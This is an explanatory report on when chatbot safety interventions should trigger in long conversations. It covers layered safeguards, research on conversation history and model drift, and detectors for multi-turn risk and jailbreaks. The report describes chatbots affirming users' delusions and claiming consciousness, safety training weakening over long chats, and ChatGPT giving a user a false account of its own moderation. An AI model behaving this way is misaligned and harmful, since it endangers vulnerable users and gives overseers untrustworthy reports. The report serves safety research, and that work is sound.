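# When Safety Interventions Should Trigger in Long Conversations and Relationships with AI

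## What a safety intervention is and what can set it off

A safety intervention is anything a chatbot system does to change or stop an interaction because of risk. It can be a gentle question in the middle of a chat, an account ban, or a report to the police. The risks discussed here are mainly suicide and self-harm, delusion, and violence against others. Conversations involving these risks are a tiny share of chatbot use but still involve a great many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users of ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, have chats that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share held steady, about 1.35 million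 people have such chats each week.

Deciding when to act is much of the difficulty. Nora, an invented user, writes to a chatbot most evenings for five weeks. At first she asks about sleep and complains about her job. Then she asks for recipes for one, because her flatmate has moved out. She asks what her guitar is worth, but decides to give it to her nephew. She wants help writing to a brother she has not spoken to in years, in a warm letter that doesn't ask for a reply. She asks how to hand over the passwords for the household bills. In the fifth week she asks who might take in an elderly cat, and mentions that she feels calmer than she has in months.

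Each of these messages has an ordinary explanation, and many people moving abroad send the same ones. Together, they could also come from someone putting her affairs in order before a suicide. At which message should the system act? Asking Nora a question after she mentions the guitar would be early enough to help, but the same rule would mean asking everyone who gives away a guitar. By the message about the cat, the evidence is much stronger, but there may be little time left. A system that waits for Nora to state an intention outright will rarely intervene by mistake, but she may never state one.

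### The layers of a deployed chatbot

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes "a stack of layered safeguards" for making that decision. The layers differ in how much of Nora's five weeks they cover.

The first layer of intervention is the model's own reply. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, answer distress with supportive language and point people to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Because the reply itself is the intervention, this layer needs no separate alert and suits something as light as asking why Nora is giving things away. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, so a model that correctly suggests a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent may, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own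 rules. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk and in 86% of multi-turn scenarios. The two tests used different material, so length alone may not explain the difference.

Message-level classifiers are automated detectors, often small AI models, that run alongside the main model and sort text into categories such as "possible self-harm". OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. They check both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and the system blocks replies that go against the model's safety training, with stricter protection for minors and people who have not logged in. Detection can also trigger safety routing, which passes a sensitive part of a chat to a different model that OpenAI considers better suited to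 it. None of this would catch Nora's case, because each of her messages is acceptable on its own and the warning signs appear only when the messages are read together.

Conversation-level judgment tries to assess messages in combination. A separate detector can do this by keeping a running score as messages come in. OpenAI has instead built much of this judgment into the chatbot. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to interpret later requests in light of earlier signs of distress. In the company's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The post gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell from these figures how often the model still fails.

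If Nora opened a new chat every evening, a system that read each conversation perfectly but separately would still miss the pattern. OpenAI introduced safety summaries to address this problem. They are short, temporary notes that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation into later ones. A separate model writes them, only in rare, high-risk situations. This restriction protects privacy, but it makes a case like Nora's harder to catch, because the model has to recognize the guitar as relevant on the evening she mentions it. Otherwise, there will be no note to connect it with the cat.

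Account-level detection covers a user's activity as a whole. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material) among the company's tools. When these tools flag an account or a conversation, trained staff read it in context and can dismiss the flag, investigate further or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

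Self-harm cases can be handled differently. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then aim to assess the case in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief notice that gives the general reason but doesn't include the chat.

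Human review reduces mistakes but takes time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the material they are supposed to read. Improving the classifier does not shorten their backlog, and making it more sensitive adds to the backlog because more conversations are flagged for review.

Detection also achieves nothing unless it leads to action. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of chats between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks's belief that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tooling repeatedly flags the messages ChatGPT sent him. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him that his distress "automatically triggers"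 an internal moderation flag. Adler counts this among ChatGPT's false promises, which shows that a chatbot's account of its own safety system is poor evidence of what that system does.

### How other companies' systems differ

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, compared the main AI developers as of early 2026 in its primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026). The primer found that the companies have at least some filter on single messages and that all of them have trouble with long conversations. Most have public policies on suicide and self-harm, but fewer clearly document how they detect it. The practices they describe differ most in what happens after detection.

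Anthropic runs a classifier over active conversations on Claude.ai. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner appears with helplines for the user's region, and the chat continues. The criteria are deliberately broad, and according to Anthropic's published protocol, the banner can also appear when someone asks how to help a friend in distress or works on fiction with significant themes of suicide. Broad criteria are reasonable for a banner because a novelist who sees one by mistake loses very little. Under the protocol, staff also assess concerns raised outside the automated system, such as reports from users or third parties, for how specific and imminent the danger is. The protocol has no equivalent of the trusted contact.

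*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes two levels of intervention in Google's chatbot Gemini. A conversation that suggests a need for mental health information brings up a "Help is available" module. Signs of a potential suicide or self-harm crisis bring up a one-touch interface for calling, texting or chatting with a hotline, and that option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. This looks like a change, because two months earlier Saltz and Leibowicz had summarised Google's approach as redirecting users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

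Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, has published the least. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that the company said it would show a pop-up with a suicide prevention hotline when it detected language about suicide or self-harm. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company tied the pop-up to "certain phrases" in the user's input. This is the simplest form of message-level detection, and Nora never types such a phrase. It is hard to tell from outside whether the company now uses a more advanced method. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policy documents, noted in May 2026 that Character.AI's Safety Center page gives no specific criteria for moderation.

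### Triggers, thresholds and errors

The condition that sets off an intervention is its trigger. Most of the triggers above depend on what people write, but a trigger can also depend on elapsed time. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. California requires operators of companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user, to give reminders at least every three hours to users they know to be minors. The reminders must tell them to take a break and that they are not talking to a human, according to *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a newer bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed further bills to protect children, including limits on chatbot sessions. Time-based triggers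 avoid the risk of misinterpreting what someone writes, but they wouldn't help Nora, whose chats might last ten minutes.

AB 1988, as introduced in April 2026, would base interventions on both what a user says and how often they say it. The bill defines a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that in context reasonably indicates a wish to harm oneself or others. The first such statement would trigger a warning and a referral to 988. A second within 72 hours would suspend the chatbot's replies until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

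When a trigger depends on an estimate of risk, the threshold is the estimated level at which the system acts. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its systems had failed to block some content, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was, and said that it was tuning the thresholds. An estimate that is too low and a threshold that is too high are separate faults. Lowering the threshold compensates for either but causes more false alarms.

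A false alarm is an intervention when there is no danger, such as showing a suicide hotline banner to a man who is giving away his guitar because he is emigrating. A miss is a failure to intervene when there is danger. Reducing one with a given classifier generally increases the other. The balance is especially hard to strike for rare events. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

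Detection delay is the number of turns between the point where risk first appears and the point where the system reacts. If Nora mentions the guitar in her 60th message and the chatbot first asks about her safety after the 85th, the delay is 25 turns. Someone who thinks the risk only became visible with the letter to her brother, in message 70, would count 15. People have to judge where the risk began, and they usually do so afterwards, knowing the outcome. Turns are also a poor measure of time, since 25 of them may span one night or two weeks.

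### Timing and manner

Whether an intervention comes early or late is one question. Whether it is abrupt or graduated is another, and discussions of chatbot safety often run the two together. An abrupt intervention ends or sharply changes the interaction without warning or transition. A graduated one starts mildly, or at least explains itself, and leaves the person some way to respond. All four combinations are possible in Nora's case:

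| | Graduated | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | After the guitar, the chatbot asks how she has been feeling lately. | After the guitar, the chat closes and a hotline number takes its place. |
| **Late** | After the cat, the chatbot mentions the goodbyes it has helped with, asks directly about suicide and keeps talking while it offers a helpline. | After the cat, the operator locks her account without explanation. |

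A late intervention need not be abrupt. Clinical practice gives little support for assuming that a hard stop is the cautious choice once the estimated risk is high. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a system which immediately ends the conversation and displays a crisis number is not necessarily giving adequate support by clinical standards. They contrast it with the "warm handoff", in which a provider personally connects someone to a higher level of care. They also describe how trained laypeople on crisis hotlines ask outright whether someone is thinking of self-harm, persuade the person to accept help and then refer them to it, none of which depends on having intervened earlier.

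The pause in AB 1988 is firm but not entirely abrupt. The chatbot stops replying altogether, which is about as firm as an intervention can be short of a ban. But the user would have received a warning at the first crisis expression, and the bill forbids operators to describe the pause as a punishment. How the pause felt to the user would depend a good deal on how long the moderator's review took, and the committee's list of the bill's provisions includes no deadline for it.

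Risk can also fall before the system reacts. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people move toward crisis and back toward stability, sometimes within a single conversation. A late intervention may therefore reach someone who is already past the worst. Nora's remark that she feels calmer could mean that she is recovering or that she has made up her mind. At that point, asking her would do more to find out which is true than showing a hotline banner or locking her account.

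## How the history of a conversation shapes risk and response

Two people send a chatbot the same message, asking who might take in an elderly cat. One has just opened a new chat, while the other, Nora, is five weeks into hers. A list of rehoming charities is a good answer for the first person but could be a serious failure for Nora, depending on what she has said earlier.

This is path dependence, meaning that two conversations can end in the same message and still differ in what should or will come next. Here *m* is the latest message and *h* is everything before it, including any safety summary from an earlier chat. Three things may depend on *h* as well as *m*: the probability of a given reply, the danger (the probability that the person comes to harm), and the effect of intervening (the probability of harm if the system does nothing minus the probability if it steps in). History can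 affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, Nora's history raises the danger, but a chatbot that treats her last message as a question about cats will answer her exactly as it would answer a stranger.

A conversation's history can be evidence of danger or help cause it. The guitar and the letter to her brother are evidence about Nora even if the chatbot had no influence on her. Weeks of replies that encourage a delusion may help cause the danger that follows. Evidence of danger is enough to justify triggering an intervention. It is much harder to establish whether intervening in week two would have made week five safer, because that requires knowing what caused the danger.

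### Three mechanisms

A chatbot produces each reply from the text it receives, which normally includes the conversation so far. That text contains its own earlier replies, and it tends to stay consistent with them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this self-consistency in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write its final answer again. The tasks, which included arithmetic, database queries and code, were unrelated to mental health.

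Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but many individual results changed. About half of the pass-or-fail tasks that had failed now succeeded, and about 15% of those that had succeeded now failed. Coding got worse, presumably because the earlier replies had contained usable drafts. Rerunning a conversation without edits can also change a result, but when Li and colleagues checked for this in a smaller set, the edited versions still did much better than the unedited reruns. So a model's earlier replies do influence its later ones, sometimes helpfully. Models seem poor at telling which earlier replies are worth following. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that final answers stay about equally close to the preceding reply whether the conversation ends well or badly.

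Refusals carry over especially strongly from one response to the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked three open models series of related questions and counted how often a behavior repeated in the next response. On one set of unsafe requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. False statements and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) carried over less. Some of the gap in refusal rates may arise because Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, so a request likely to be refused often followed another such request. The carry-over weakened when they shuffled the topics, but that could happen whether the models were influenced by their earlier responses or were just responding similarly to similar questions.

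Chatbots also tend to stay consistent with their own earlier messages in delusional chats. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. In its statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's past messages on its future ones, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

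Early instructions can also lose their effect as a conversation continues. Companies usually open a conversation with hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and users add their own. These can drop out of the text the model is able to read. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, so the start of a chat was gone after a handful of exchanges (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026, *“AI Psychosis” in Context*). Some newer models can take in more than a million tokens, or word fragments, which makes this rarer. But an instruction can remain in the text and still lose influence as the conversation gets longer. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, review earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the model's attention spreads over more text.

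Safety training works differently, since it shapes the model's internal weights. It can't drop out of a conversation, but the conversation can outweigh it.

Models seem to forget their system instructions in long conversations partly because they imitate their own earlier replies, including those in which they followed the user against the instructions. *IHDec* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with neutral ones, and the model then kept to its system instructions better as the conversation went on.

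The conversation can also change the user. Li and colleagues' method deliberately leaves this out by replaying the same user messages whatever the chatbot replies, whereas real users adapt. Mehta and colleagues' model fit the chat logs much better when the chatbot's delusional messages could influence the user than when only the user could influence the chatbot. That evidence rests on the order of events, and something outside the chat, such as a run of sleepless nights, could be influencing what both the user and the chatbot say. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) finds that, in a mathematical model, even an ideally rational user can spiral into delusion when talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still pick only the facts that fit what the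 user already believes.

A person's reliance on a chatbot can grow alongside belief, until it is the only source they trust. This reliance matters most for how the person responds to an intervention. A correction that would have seemed like ordinary advice in the first week may feel like a betrayal in the fifth, or it may be the only warning the person will listen to. Tests that score a chatbot's replies can't show which reaction the person will have.

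### Length is a poor substitute for history

All three mechanisms can have more effect in a long conversation, but in the tasks Li and colleagues tested, the content of the earlier replies mattered, not their length. On 264 conversations, they replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged," repeated until each replacement was as long as the original. The average gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 when they used the word once.

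The number of turns is just as unreliable. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng (2026) ran long mental-health dialogues with three models to see when each would cross a safety boundary. This took an average of 9.21 turns when the pressure followed a fixed progression and 4.64 when it adapted to the model. A rule that became stricter at turn eight would take effect just before the average failure under fixed pressure, but well after it under adaptive pressure.

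Conversation length still has some effect after accounting for a chatbot's tendency to repeat its earlier behavior. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real users' transcripts with varying amounts of the earlier conversation included, and controlled for how often the earlier chatbot replies had shown the same behavior. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of replies discouraging harm by about 4 points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy or on replies that facilitated harm.

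Even this doesn't isolate the effect of length, because 100 more messages from a delusional conversation also contain more of the user's delusion. A clean test would add the same amount of small talk to a dangerous conversation. Nicholls and colleagues didn't run that test, and they concede that length alone can't explain their results. They think an equally long but unremarkable chat would be unlikely to do the same damage.

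### What OpenAI reported, and what a later test found

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that safety training may degrade over a long exchange. The company was describing its systems at the time and didn't identify a mechanism. Its example, in which a model refers a user to a hotline early on but gives a rule-breaking answer many messages later, could involve any of the three.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported progress, estimating that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations based on real-world scenarios chosen because they were likely to make a model fail. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new GPT-5 model scored 91% for compliance with the company's guidelines by automated grading, up from 77% for the previous version. On difficult conversations about other mental health problems, such as psychosis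 and mania, the score rose from 27% to 92%.

These are large improvements by OpenAI's own definition of a good reply, but experts don't fully agree on what a good reply is. The clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. The long conversations that OpenAI highlighted also involved requests for self-harm or suicide instructions. Testing how a chatbot handles these requests is essential, but the right response to them is fairly clear. A chatbot could respond correctly every time and still gradually begin to affirm someone's delusion.

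*DelusionEval* tests for that more directly. Moore and colleagues drew 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm. They gave a range of models the real transcript leading up to each user message, had them reply, and used an AI judge to check the replies for 16 behaviors. When they added 350 earlier messages, the models more often failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts (41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%). GPT-5.4, a later model than any in OpenAI's October report, gave more delusional replies and discouraged violence less often as the history grew.

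The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact rates. Moore and colleagues set the judge's cutoffs to avoid false positives, so the judge probably misses some replies that do discourage self-harm, which would inflate both rates. The longer test also requires conversations with 350 earlier messages, so the two rates may come from slightly different cases.

### Five chatbots and the same delusional conversation

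Nicholls and colleagues, at the City University of New York and King's College London, came close to testing path dependence directly. They kept the final message the same and changed only what came before it. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. By the end, the chatbot had adopted a name and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee log evidence for the simulation.

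In December 2025 the team sent five chatbots test messages about matters such as stopping psychiatric medication or withdrawing from family. The messages came with none of this conversation, its first 50 turns, or all 116. Each chatbot received twelve messages at all three lengths and four more only with the full history, for a total of 200 replies. Human raters scored 195 of them from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviors, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as challenging it or pointing to outside help.

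| Chatbot | Mean risk | Mean safety | As the history grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk was already 1.65 with no history and did not change significantly |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 with no history to 2.08 with all of it |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 1.50 to 2.12; safety fell from 0.71 to 0.31 to 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then slipped to 2.47 |
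| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | After 50 turns, risk had fallen from 0.33 to 0.04 and safety had risen from 1.71 to 2.71 |

The same history affected the chatbots in opposite ways. When asked whether it was conscious, GPT-4o said no without the history, but described itself as an emergent mind with the full history. When asked for experiments to test the simulation, GPT-5.2 Instant at first suggested some perceptual tests, apparently taking the request as philosophical curiosity. After 50 turns, the conversation had given it the evidence it needed to recognize the problem, so it refused and told Lee that his interpretations were becoming fixed in a way that could put him at risk.

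If the same history can make some chatbots safer and others more dangerous, long chats are not inherently unsafe. Short tests can therefore make GPT-4o look safer, and GPT-5.2 less safe, than they are in long chats. Although the chatbots' replies differed, Lee was in a worse state at turn 116 than at turn 1 whichever one answered him, and a better reply at that point doesn't undo his decline.

The study is also small. Most results rest on one reply to each of 12 messages, in one scenario, and its 30,000 tokens are few compared with real cases that run to thousands of messages. Every chatbot also started from earlier replies written by GPT-5.0 Instant. This kept the comparison fair, but a safer chatbot might never have led Lee that far, and it might reject another model's mistakes more readily than its own.

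GPT-5.2 improved with history, while the later GPT-5.4 got worse with it in *DelusionEval*. The kind of message tested may explain the difference. Nicholls and colleagues ended each history with a message designed to be clinically alarming. Moore and colleagues scored the reply to every user message in a stretch of real conversation, including those between the alarming ones. A model might use history well when something prompts it to look back, but still drift along with the user the rest of the time. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the *DelusionEval* result is more worrying for someone like Nora, who never sends an alarming message.

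### Drift and differences between generations

Models also differ in how long they take to recognize a problem when the earlier replies in the conversation are their own. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The fictional user starts with work stress and worries about online tracking, then slides into psychosis. GPT-4o first described the situation in clinical terms on day 22, GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never did.

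Intervening earlier was not always better. On day 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted a clinical framing and advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues class this response as premature, because he had so far reported only stress, oddly well-targeted ads and a bad night spent thinking about being watched. The two GPT-5.1 models had the opposite fault. They recognized the crisis and stayed supportive but never suggested a break from the chatbot, which had become part of the delusion. With Claude Opus 4.1, a real user would have had three weeks of engagement and then an almost overnight reversal on day 21. Each model had only one run, and the scripted user never reacted to a reply, so the exact days matter less than the variation among models.

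OpenAI's models have improved unevenly. In the main *DelusionEval* test, 32.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies showed delusional behavior, compared with about 50% of GPT-4o's and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, scored 2,100 replies from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in scripted ten-turn conversations. Average crisis detection rose from 8.41 out of 10 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The gap in crisis detection was much wider at a critical moment in a scenario about a minor who self-harms. GPT-4o scored only 3.6 as the disclosure began, whereas GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

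Most of these tests used the API, the programming interface for developers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026) compared the API with the public chat interface in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, in line with the other studies. But results differed greatly between the two interfaces, so rates from API tests may not hold for the chat interface.

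### Does correction work better early?

If earlier turns shape later ones, it seems to follow that a correction should come as soon as possible. At turn 10 the chatbot has few replies to stay consistent with and the user has little invested, but by turn 60 the same correction has to overcome fifty more turns. Work on ordinary tasks offers some support for this. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarizes work in which models commit to a wrong interpretation early and then struggle to recover.

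The argument contains two claims, that harm builds up while nobody intervenes and that a given correction becomes less effective as the history grows. The first is hard to dispute if the replies are harmful. To test the second, researchers would need to copy one conversation at, say, turns 10, 30 and 60, insert the same correction in each copy, and follow each for the same number of turns. They would also need an uncorrected copy from each point for comparison, because the danger at turn 60 may be higher anyway. No published experiment seems to have done this, either with people or with simulated users in distress.

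Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and neutralized one earlier reply at a time, regenerating the replies that followed. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one such edit improved the outcome, and in most of those, editing any of several replies helped. Edits to earlier replies did slightly better, but the correlation was weak (−0.14), and distance from the final message made almost no difference. This counts against a simple rule that earlier is better. However, deleting a bad reply from the record is easier than correcting it in front of the user, and the user's messages in the study stayed the same after each edit.

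Where trouble starts in a conversation may matter more than the turn number. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports experiments that interrupted a model's problem-solving, and argues for intervening just before its chances of success drop sharply. The same words also worked substantially better as a new user message than when inserted into the model's own text. An outside correction may be better at breaking the model's tendency to stay consistent with itself than one it has to produce on its own.

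Leins and colleagues compared timing more directly, although their models played students with ADHD and "drift" meant departing from that role. In 1,200 simulated conversations, reminders triggered when a monitor detected drift worked no better than reminders on a fixed schedule. The content of the reminders mattered much more than their timing. Repeating the full role description cut drift by 35 to 38%, while a short instruction about the specific behavior that had slipped cut it by 87%. Because both schedules spread reminders across the conversation, the study can't show whether one early correction works better than one late one.

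Mehta and colleagues' estimates also suggest that past messages lose their influence on a chatbot fairly quickly. The effect of one of its own delusional messages halves after about 2.5 further replies, so only about 6% remains after ten. The effect lasts because new delusional messages keep renewing it. By these estimates, a chatbot that held to a correction for ten replies would lose most of the old influence, whether at turn 20 or turn 60. The same may not be true of the user. The statistical model assumes that every influence fades in this way, so it cannot detect a lasting change in whom someone trusts.

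A chatbot can still correct itself late in a conversation, although by then it has more mistakes to admit. After all 116 turns, Claude Opus 4.5 typically stopped the exchange, admitted that it had helped build the delusion and urged Lee to turn to other people. It also slipped a few times, once arguing against recruiting followers while assuring him that the awakening was real. Nicholls and colleagues think that openly admitting earlier mistakes makes a late change of course more believable, but they did not test this on real users.

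Path dependence also makes correcting too early more harmful, because a mistaken intervention becomes part of the history. Simhi and colleagues' results suggest that a model that has refused once is especially likely to refuse again. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its clinical reading on day 3 and held a firm version of it on 26 of the 30 days. That was fortunate because the user's script was heading for psychosis. But a user who had only slept badly and read too much about online tracking would have been treated as ill for most of the month.

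## How a classifier scores a conversation as it unfolds

If the same message can be harmless after one history and alarming after another, a detector needs both the message and its history. It also has to work during the conversation, without knowing how it ends.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. A conversation is a series of turns, *x1*, *x2*, ..., *xT*, each a message from the user or the chatbot. After turn *t*, the detector uses the turns so far to compute a risk score *p*(*t*), which estimates the probability that the conversation is dangerous. The alarm goes off at the first turn where *p*(*t*) reaches the threshold.

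Every turn gives this kind of alarm another chance to go off by mistake. If each harmless message had a 1 in 1,000 chance of pushing the score over the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless chat with 200 user messages would have about an 18% chance of setting off the alarm. The true figure would be lower because real scores aren't independent, and a chat that looks harmless at turn 50 will usually still look harmless at turn 51. But a threshold that works well in ten-turn tests may produce a lot of false alarms among people who chat for weeks.

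### Three scoring rules

The simplest rule scores each message on its own, so *p*(*t*) depends only on *xt*. This is fast and takes little compute, and a reviewer can see at once which message set off the alarm. But it gives Nora's question about the cat the same score it would give if a stranger had asked it.

Another approach is to re-evaluate the whole conversation after every turn. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) reports a small test of this approach, in which a general-purpose language model looked for signs that a user was forming a one-sided attachment to a chatbot. The model judged each dialogue five times, and three sensitivity settings determined how many of the five judgments had to agree. Across 30 artificial dialogues, it sometimes detected the problem in the user's first message. This is weak evidence that the approach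 works quickly, because a dialogue written to illustrate a problem may reveal it sooner than a real conversation would.

Rereading a conversation also takes more computation as it grows. Chatbots run on transformers, a type of neural network that normally compares every token with every other token, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. In an example from Hu and colleagues, processing 24 turns of 256 tokens each as one text takes about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the network, while processing the turns separately would take about 1.6 million.

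The third rule keeps a running total. After each message, the system adds the message's score and subtracts a fixed allowance, but never lets the total fall below zero. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and factories have used it since the 1950s to notice when a process drifts out of adjustment. The allowance represents a normal amount of gloom in a conversation, so only the excess accumulates. The system stores only one number, so this takes hardly more computing than scoring messages alone.

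### A ten-turn example

Suppose someone in growing danger sends a chatbot ten messages, one per turn, and a message-level classifier gives them the scores in the table. One system raises an alarm when a single message scores at least 0.8. Another keeps a running total with an allowance of 0.2 and raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.5. The last row shows the running total for a novelist whose messages about a grim but harmless chapter all score 0.35.

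| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message score, person in danger | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Running total, person in danger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.6** | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Running total, novelist | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | **0.60** | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.50 |

The single-message rule fires at turn 10. The running-total rule fires at turn 7, although no message up to then has scored above 0.4. Those three turns could matter a great deal. But the running-total rule also fires for the novelist, at turn 4, sooner than for the person in danger.

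Adjusting the running total doesn't solve this. If the alarm level is raised from 0.5 to 1, the novelist sets off the alarm at turn 7 and the person in danger sets it off at turn 9. If the allowance is raised to 0.35 instead, the novelist never sets off the alarm, but the person in danger doesn't set it off until turn 10, which is no better than the single-message rule.

On these two conversations, a single-message threshold of 0.4 would do better than both systems, because it would trigger at turn 6 and never flag the novelist. But it can overreact to a stray remark. A student who writes that an essay is killing her might score 0.6 and trigger it at once. Her running total would rise only to 0.4 and, if her next messages scored 0.1 each, return to zero four turns later. The running total tends to ignore brief spikes like this one, but a steady dark mood can push it into a false alarm. How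 much each of these mistakes matters depends on the harms weighed in setting the threshold.

A running total wouldn't catch Nora either. Her messages about the guitar and the cat might score 0.05 each, so her total would stay at zero for five weeks. The method can help only when individual messages are at least mildly worrying. A classifier that reads the whole conversation could catch a case like hers. It could also avoid flagging the novelist, who may have explained in her first message that she was writing a novel.

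### Keeping track of a long conversation

Some detectors published in 2026 are designed to keep the benefits of rereading with less computation. Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built one with two levels. A small language model first reads each turn separately and condenses it into a list of numbers. A second network reads the condensed turns in order and can also use individual words from any of them.

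Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, including 5,856 in which a user was maneuvering a chatbot into breaking its rules. It flagged 92.1% of those and 2.8% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model given the same task, flagged 78.3% of the unsafe conversations and 5.8% of the safe ones. When the researchers replaced the detector's second level with a plain average of the condensed turns, it flagged only 75.6% of the unsafe conversations and raised more false alarms. A plain average, like a running total, doesn't account for how the turns relate to one another, so this drop gives a rough idea of how much those relations matter.

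The detector would still do poorly with a relationship that lasts for weeks because it keeps only the 24 most recent turns. Nora's guitar would have dropped out long before she mentioned the cat. Hu and colleagues also scored finished conversations. They define a turn-by-turn alarm, but their main results don't include a detection delay.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, start from the cases that a message-level classifier misses. They use the term "conversational risk accumulation" for a harmful conversation in which every turn scores below the message-level threshold but a detector that remembers earlier turns would still cross its own. Their framework tracks three things as a conversation proceeds:

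- how far it has moved from its opening topic
- how much sensitive information the chatbot has given out in total about each person or organization
- whether the chatbot is refusing less often than before

A weighted sum of these signals did little better than guessing. Given one risky conversation and one harmless one, it scored the risky one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Poor measurement may be partly why. The refusal signal relied on a list of typical phrases, and its labels matched those of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, on only 11.5% of 200 turns.

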